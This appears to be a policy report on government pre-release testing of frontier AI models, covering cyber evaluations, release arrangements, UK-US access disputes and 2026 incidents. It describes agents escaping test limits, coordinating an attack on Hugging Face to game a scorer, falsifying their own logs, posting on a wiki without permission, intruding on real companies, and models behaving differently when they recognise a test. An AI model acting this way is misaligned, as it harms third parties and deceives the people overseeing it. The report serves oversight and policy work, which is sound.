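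The increase from three successes to six could be due to chance. If nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, the later version would get six or more about 18% of the time. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the later version also solved Cooling Tower, a network no model had solved before, which makes a real improvement more likely. The retest was valuable either way, because Anthropic had given the later version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first test alone would have described a model that the partners were no longer using.

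The Zero Energy result is much less likely to be luck. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Engadget quotes UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

The network was easier to attack than a real company's in several ways. No human or AI security team was responding to the intrusion. The testers had turned off a Windows password-protection feature because it did not work well with their simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The head start from the setup error also helped. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The test shows that the models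 can work out an attack on a hardened network unaided, but not whether they could do so while a competent security team was trying to stop them.

### Who decides on release

| Arrangement | Who decides on release | What officials can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Developer | Tell the developer, which may make voluntary improvements |
| UK AISI's agreements | Developer | Tell the developer; warn those at risk |
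| Executive Order 14409 | Developer, though officials help choose the early partners | Advise; the order's scheme allows no licensing |
| US export controls | Commerce Department, for users abroad and foreign nationals | Refuse or restrict a license |
| EU AI Act | Developer at first | Require safety measures; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Under the voluntary arrangements, a developer can choose not to have its model tested. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Two months later, UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release, though it had gained no new powers in between.

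Crossing a threshold does not always stop a release. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability, and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the safeguards and chose to release the model. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results on December 1, when customers already had the model.

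Many flaws have been fixed, but hardly any releases are known to have changed because of a government test. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but the public does not know whether a test result prompted them. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed a finding by researchers at Amazon, not by government testers. Outsiders do not know the results of most CAISI evaluations or how the developers responded, so nobody outside government can calculate how often testing makes a difference.

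The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, used the Zero Energy result to urge organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, watch continuously for intruders, and take old systems offline if they can't be maintained. He acknowledged that the advice wasn't new, but said it had become more urgent. A government without power over a release can still use what it learns to protect the likely victims, and a result is far more useful for this before release than two weeks after.

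### What a clean result leaves out

A clean result covers only what the testers tried. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, a difficult intrusion test, but with its cyber filters off it had taken two of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July evaluation. Testers need to test separately whether a model can carry out a difficult intrusion and whether it stays within limits.

Scores can also understate a model's capability. UK AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may be the more common danger.

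Another problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. In a pre-release test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. In Anthropic's own audits, recognition of a test seemed to influence what the model did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company barely estimates how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

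A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and the usual worry is that this good behavior will disappear in real use. The model may also behave worse, perhaps only because it treats the situation as a game. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports an OpenAI finding that models more inclined to think about how they would be graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests.

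Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, advise evaluators against dismissing bad behavior just because a model calls the scene a simulation. In replications of the July evaluation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. When a model recognizes a test, evaluators should therefore treat bad behavior as important evidence and good behavior as rather weak evidence.

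More realistic tests would help, but testers cannot make a test environment perfectly realistic, and models keep getting better at spotting the differences. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of internal use and AI agents that search for misbehavior. Records of real work are the most useful check on the problem of models recognizing tests, but before release a model has done real work only inside the company.

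### Models already in use inside the company

A model can cause harm before customers get it, which the usual testing schedule does not account for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits inside the company and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An evaluation timed to a public launch could not have prevented this. In her September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government whether developers' testing was sufficiently robust and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

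According to Inc. Russia's summary, UK AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warns that companies increasingly use their strongest models only internally for months and may never release some, so governments risk learning late what the best models can do. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it already had a newer internal model.

Earlier access, before broad internal use begins, is the simplest remedy. The 2025 partnerships show that developers can share unfinished safeguards without obvious harm to their business. The model will still change before launch, though it won't always become more capable. According to Anthropic's documentation, the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one the company released. Early tests also provide little information about safeguards the developer hasn't built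 yet.

Continuous access deals with this better. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that sustained work finds deeper flaws than a single evaluation, and the ChatGPT Agent case supports this, since CAISI needed to know the system before it could combine the flaws. The release schedule is an even stronger argument. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, and a separate 30-day evaluation of each would have occupied a team for three of those months. But continuous access requires a government to have skilled staff at every developer. It also creates working friendships, which make conversations more candid but may make reports more lenient. And a long relationship doesn't guarantee access to the next model, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

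Neither remedy is enough if testers examine only the model. The risk from internal use also depends on the agents' permissions, who watches them and how fast staff can stop them. A test of internal use would give an agent the permissions it has at the company and set tasks that encourage it to exceed them. Testers would then measure how often the company's monitoring catches the agent doing so and how long staff take to respond. METR's review of possible rogue deployments at four companies is the closest existing example. Such a test is intrusive, since outsiders learn where the company's defenses are weak, and its results go out of date whenever the company changes the agents' permissions.

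It is still the remedy that most directly addresses what happened in July. A workable agreement would tie access to an internal event, such as the day a developer first lets a new model run as an agent with access to its code, rather than to the launch date. Testers could spend the first few days on the agents' permissions and monitoring and check the public safeguards later. UK AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring and on the transparency of automated AI research. Burnham's principles for a G20 agreement in 2027 include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Until such checks are compulsory, a developer can exclude its internal models from them.

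### Staged release

If tests produce a worrying result, the developer can release the model in stages instead of giving it to everyone at once or withholding it. Selected partners get the model first, ideally those who can use it to fix the weaknesses it could help others attack. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software.

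Developers can also apply different safeguards to different users, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that classifiers in Fable 5.2 block high-risk cyber requests and most biology research, and an older model answers instead. Organizations that need the blocked functions can apply for Mythos through verification programs. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor and was equally robust. Government testers could usefully check that claim, since a company gains customers by loosening its filters.

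Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery rate of Mythos 5.1, so defenders who have fixed the bugs one model found may also need early access to the next.

Critics doubt that the precaution achieves much when competitors don't share it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays their point that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The head start ends once a rival sells a similar model to the public. This is a reason for governments to coordinate release timing across companies, which no developer can do alone.

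Staged release also suits some risks much better than others. A software company can patch a flaw in hours or weeks, but developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer than a preview lasts. For biological risks, a limited release mainly keeps the dangerous functions from people the developer doesn't know, and it may have to last indefinitely. Staged release does not stop an agent from misbehaving when a trusted partner uses it, and an open model cannot be released in stages because the first recipient can copy the weights.

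Before the first stage, the developer and the government should agree on what would justify moving to the next. Without such conditions, a limited release tends to end when a competitor launches. For a cyber risk, they might require that partners have fixed the most serious flaws the model found, and that red teamers have failed to defeat the public version's safeguards within a set number of hours.

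## Sharing access among governments

The companies with the strongest models are mostly American, but several governments want to test those models before release. A developer that agrees to every request must give more people access to an unreleased model and answer many of the same questions repeatedly. If it agrees to only one, the other governments must trust that government's results or wait to test the model themselves after release. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them.

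### Four arrangements compared

Governments can test in parallel, each under its own agreement with the developer. They can test jointly, planning and dividing the work together. One government can test first and the others afterwards. Or only one can test, and the others can rely on its results.

The table assumes two governments that each need 28 calendar days, which is roughly the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

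| Arrangement | Time taken | Security | Duplicated work | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel testing | 28 days | Two teams hold access at once | High | Each government depends on the developer |
| Joint testing | 28 days plus planning | Two teams, or one shared site | Low | Each also depends on its partner |
| One government first | 56 days | One team at a time | High | The second government needs the first one's consent |
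| Relying on another's results | 28 days plus the time to pass them on | One team | None | Almost complete |

Having governments test a model one after another becomes impractical as their number grows. Three governments would need 84 days, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after about two months.

Parallel testing is the fastest arrangement, but each additional team adds risk. If each of five teams had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak during an evaluation, the chance of at least one leak would be 4.9%. Agents can also attack outsiders during testing. In August 2026, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* counted UK AISI's own tests among several in which this had happened, and noted that testers took at least several days to notice. Remote testing makes theft of the weights less likely, but it does not stop an agent that a tester has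 connected to the open internet from attacking outsiders.

Duplicated work has some value, because two teams working independently can estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws in a model's safeguards, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The first team caught half of the second team's flaws, so it probably caught about half of all the flaws. That implies a total of about 20 (10 × 8 / 4), of which the teams have found 14, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. A single team cannot make this estimate, and neither can teams that share notes from the first day, so joint testers might work separately for a week before comparing results.

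Relying on another government's testing takes the fewest resources, and it can work well if the results come with the model version, test conditions and transcripts. A conclusion without these details is much less useful. The testing government may also leave things out. If its intelligence services want to use a software flaw that the model found, it has a reason not to tell even an ally about it.

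### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US institute had no agreements with developers yet, so at first it relied on the British institute. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and passed the results to the US institute, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

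Once the US institute had its own agreements, the institutes worked together. In November 2024 they published a joint pre-release evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the US institute's first evaluation. They tested the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* gives the main results. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biology questions, but beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools. Jailbreaks also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

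A joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The US institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to developers, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That would spare a company from reconciling two sets of advice.

The cooperation continued under President Trump. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. But the assessment is weak evidence of how well the partnership would work for an American model, because neither government had to worry about giving the other early access to its own companies' products.

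### The US request to test first

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge first reported the request on September 24, 2026, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

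The senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said this was because "they're American companies" and because it had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The second claim is hard to check. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on June 16 that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. US agencies may still have seen those models first, so both statements could be true. But if such a policy existed in the spring, it did not prevent British testers from getting access before launch.

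The request fit what the White House had been doing since June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that under Executive Order 14409, the US government would preview models before any trusted partner. Later in June, the cyber director's office and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in July that the government would now have to approve the companies' lists of early partners, though a White House official denied giving approvals and called participation voluntary.

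Anthropic appears to have complied. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on September 9, two weeks before Politico's story, that Anthropic had released the model without giving it to UK AISI. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and mentioned coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that Anthropic left out UK AISI because of the US request. That is likely, but Anthropic gave no public explanation and declined to comment to Politico.

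It is unclear whether OpenAI complied, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg. UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, on September 28, so it had access by then, but it may not have had access before the release.

The British government did not object publicly. In a statement reported in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, it called the UK "a world leader in AI security" and said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. Officials played down the likely effect. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety.

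The US government has a reasonable case for some head start, because if a new model can break into federal networks, the government will want to find the weak points before more people have the model. Secrecy is a less convincing reason, since private US organizations had Mythos 5.1 while an allied government's testers did not. Delaying allied access also has drawbacks for Americans. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 led to repairs that protected users everywhere. If British testers start only after launch, customers will already be exposed to such flaws by the time the testers find them.

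### What access Britain got back

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report without confirmation from the White House or either company. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had been working with Washington to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

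The first public proof that Britain had regained access to at least one important model came on November 10, when Help Net Security listed UK AISI among the organizations that had tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Outsiders still do not know whether US agencies had to finish testing first, or how long UK AISI had. Ministers are unlikely to tell them. When a member of Parliament asked in January which companies had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

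When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still confident of testing the latest generation of models. Neither government has published a written guarantee.

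A compromise could guarantee UK AISI access to the model seven days after US agencies get it, without needing anyone's permission to start. If each team took 28 days, both would finish by day 35, compared with day 56 if UK AISI had to wait for the US agencies to finish. The US could ask for a longer delay if it found a specific danger, but it would have to give the reason and an end date.

Relying on American results would not have helped Britain in September. Officials including the national cyber director, whose office later asked to test first, had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The joint report on Kimi K3 still appeared in July, but it covered a Chinese model. CAISI may have shared results on American models privately, but the British public and Parliament could not have seen them.

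A British law might not have helped either. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such powers would work best on companies that want to sell a model in Britain. Mythos 5.1 was not offered there, and a developer facing contradictory demands from the British and American governments would probably obey the American one.

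### The international network and the AI Office

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government testing bodies, works mainly on methods. A joint exercise in July 2025 covered how to test agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

Governments need to agree on evaluation methods to share results usefully. A Japanese official cannot do much with a British score without knowing how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. The network is the obvious place to coordinate this, but it has no known power to obtain models for its members. A member without its own access still depends on a developer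 or another government.

Britain also made a bilateral agreement with Australia in May 2026, covering evaluation practice and research findings, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. The public summaries of both describe cooperation on research and safety but, unlike the 2024 agreement with the United States, do not mention access to models.

The EU AI Office is less dependent on American goodwill because it has a legal right to demand access. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU imposes a binding duty of evaluation on model developers. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it examined had the power to act on their findings.

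Accounts of the September request mention only Britain, so the United States has not openly tested the EU's right to demand access. The Commission could still demand access to a model that the United States had asked a company to withhold, and the company would risk an EU fine if it refused. The EU's position is weaker before a model is offered in Europe, because the AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market. A developer can postpone this conflict by launching in the United States first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

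### What other states can offer in return

Skilled testing is the most useful thing a government can offer. Developers have used UK AISI's findings to fix their products, and the institute has released much of its testing software for anyone to use. Few countries can match its budget, but a smaller institute could specialize, for example by testing whether safeguards hold in languages that American testers do not speak, or whether a model can attack the type of control system that runs its country's power stations.

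A government can also offer to act on what it learns. Two British pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. If a government can fix such flaws quickly, a developer has a reason to include it in an early release to defenders. Governments also hold evidence about harm in their own countries, which can help a developer find out what its agent did. In September, for example, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files on a government health portal.

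Large markets have more bargaining power because companies want access to their customers, and the EU has the most. How far its influence extends beyond Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the fuller safety documents. Others argue that the Code of Practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, which are expensive to vary by country. The second argument seems stronger for testing, since a flaw that European testers find in a shared model is also in the American version.

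Diplomacy has had mixed results. Burnham offers Britain as an "honest broker" and plans to make common principles for frontier AI the main subject of the country's G20 presidency. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", but his administration restored British access within weeks of Burnham's visit. A narrow request from an ally may therefore be more likely to succeed than a global proposal.

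Some governments want to depend less on others. Britain is putting £1.6 billion into its own AI industry, with £500 million going directly to companies and the rest to hardware. This may eventually give it influence, but it will not produce a rival to Mythos soon. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise mid-sized countries to invest only in what they can afford, to list the loss of frontier AI among their national risks, and to negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The events of June and September support the last recommendation, because both times the US government, not the developer, decided whether foreigners could have the model.

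## The incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. On September 4, outside researchers showed that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. The events had happened in a different order, with the earliest intrusion by an Anthropic model in April, the wiki activity in May and the Hugging Face attack in July.

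### DseWiki, May to July

DseWiki is a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, which anyone can edit. OpenAI was giving agents timed tests that involved looking up numbers on public statistics sites. The agents had permission to read web pages but not to post, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. They found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to help one another pass.

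*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes how an agent answered a question, waited, and then got a variation of it, five or six times in all. The system then destroyed the agent's sandbox and everything the agent had learned. An agent on the fourth question would write the earlier questions and its answers on the wiki so that another agent still on the second could prepare.

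The dates up to July in the list below come from *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), except for June 21, which tbreak reports.

- **May 11:** Agents make test edits on another wiki.
- **May 24:** They start posting on DseWiki.
- **June 2:** The wiki's moderator notices what looks like spam and starts deleting it.
- **June 16:** Activity explodes, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
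- **June 19:** The agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ".
- **June 21:** Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses look at the site. The next day the activity stops.
- **July 1–2:** Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic.
- **Late August:** Four outside researchers find the edits.
- **September 4:** The researchers publish their report, and Reuters reports that OpenAI already knew.
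- **September 5:** OpenAI acknowledges the incident.
- **September 7:** The European Commission confirms that it has an incident report from OpenAI.

The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives higher figures, 18,000 messages and 3,700 names. The number of agents is approximate because the only way to tell them apart is by the names they chose for themselves. Many were not taking the test. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 1,201 agents, counted by name, wrote on a page about a test task, while 753 others spent one evening saving links to a government data set.

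No agent seems to have organized this. De Marzo and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to copying. A page that made up a fifth of the list of recent edits had about a one-in-five chance of being the page an agent chose to write on. Agents picked names and wording in much the same way. The researchers point out that such a population is easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the convention for everyone who comes later. On a public wiki, the first writer could have been a stranger with bad intentions.

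The direct damage was small. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages, which added up to tens of hours. Some agents also tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed the description.

What OpenAI knew, and when, is still in dispute. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told the reporters that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation,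 but that denial does not address when its executives found out.

OpenAI's leaders may have learned of the activity later than some of their staff. The outside researchers think employees probably discovered it in June and shut it down, because it stopped right after the visits from OpenAI's addresses. If so, someone at the company knew 75 days before the public did. The burst of edits in July suggests that any fix was incomplete.

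After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Outsiders cannot tell, because the Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report, which may have arrived weeks before the Reuters story or just after it.

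OpenAI says it stayed silent about the wiki episode because it had treated it as misalignment, a model's failure to follow human intentions, similar to cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, with the usual procedures. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, since only the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company. But OpenAI chose the labels, and they seem to have determined who heard about each event.

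### Hugging Face, July

The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. The fullest public account of what the agents did next is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

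OpenAI started the runs on July 7 and 8, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board that others could find. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

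Unlike the agents on the wiki, these had something like management. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. By its account, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed the solutions. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

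Many of the runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity on the board fell sharply the next day. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 19, according to Willison, and disclosed it on July 21. Seetharaman and Satter report that the attack went undetected for more than a week, but do not say whether Hugging Face or OpenAI noticed it first. There may have been earlier signs, since Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* quotes Senator Josh Hawley as calling it "reckless" that OpenAI kept testing after detecting rogue behavior.

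### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. They were to spend two days on its premises, from July 29 to 31. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about how it had compiled the data, and again on August 15 and 16, when it gave them fuller records because they had noted gaps. METR published its findings on August 26.

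The investigators had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the scope at June 26 to July 13, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation process and planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR attached the same redaction statement it had used in its report on rogue deployments.

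Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry that starts after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI for future access. METR concedes part of this in a footnote. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced how they drafted and edited it, though they stand by their conclusions.

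Wildeford's comparison seems too harsh, since OpenAI twice extended the visit and supplied more data when asked. The complaint about scope is stronger. METR could explain in detail why the agents attacked, but it had no mandate to ask why the company took so long to notice or whether anyone had ignored a warning, which are the questions a regulator would ask first.

The agents did extensive research on how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a false record would just as easily mislead a human investigator who relied on the developer's logs.

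### Anthropic's three intrusions, April to July

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found all three incidents. On July 27 it notified the three affected organizations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was involved. When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had managed to reach only two of the organizations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

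In each test, Claude had to find a hidden flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have internet access.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognized in all four that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model took credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, and used them to gain further access. An internal research model scanned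 about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information about where they were. This explanation is convincing for the research model and partly convincing for Mythos 5, which reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was not. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing where it really was. Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account, and in July the company was still discussing an independent review with METR.

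The search had to be large because the events were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. If its staff had read 1,000 random transcripts, they would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

Anthropic's account does not mention telling any government. On August 10, Representative Casar led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Anthropic's reply did not address how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, or whether it had disclosed any of those events to a government body.

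### Who found the incidents

The victims could not easily understand what was happening to them. DseWiki's moderator noticed the activity within nine days, earlier than anyone at OpenAI is known to have, but took it for spam. The software registry's security system automatically removed Mythos 5's package, but Anthropic learned of the episode only when it searched its own logs. A government that waits for victims to complain will mostly receive reports of spam and malware, with nothing to connect them to an AI developer.

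Outside researchers did better with the wiki because the evidence was public. They recognized the agents by their speed and their focus on the kind of technical questions AI companies use in tests. About half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI, and the server logs pointed to a cloud service that the company sometimes uses. The wiki's operator helped them recover the deleted pages. Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more cases. By September 9, Reuters was reporting at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher had set up in 2008. Volunteers can't detect a break-in at a private company this way, because it leaves no public evidence.

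Only the developer could have found the Anthropic intrusions from the AI side, and it found them within two days of starting to look. Records of the earliest of them had been available since April, but the developer had no reason to search them until OpenAI's disclosure. That disclosure also led to the discovery on DseWiki, because the researchers began looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face attack. One company's announcement therefore brought two other sets of incidents to light within about six weeks, which is a strong argument for passing reports on to other developers instead of filing them away.

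These are also only the known cases. According to The Decoder, METR's risk report earlier in the year had already documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major AI companies. Nobody can count the incidents that left no trace or that no one has looked for.

The table counts days from the first posts on DseWiki (May 24), the start of the attack on Hugging Face (July 11) and Anthropic's earliest intrusion. Anthropic dates that intrusion only to April, so the table gives ranges for it.

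| Incident | Until the victim knew | Until the developer knew | Until a government knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 9 days, but only as spam | Disputed; 28 days if OpenAI's June visitors understood what they saw | Unknown; at most 106 days | 103 days |
| Hugging Face | Unknown; at most 10 days | 8 days | Unknown; at most 10 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic's earliest intrusion | 88–117 days, if Anthropic reached this victim at once | 85–114 days | Unknown; at most 91–120 days | 91–120 days |

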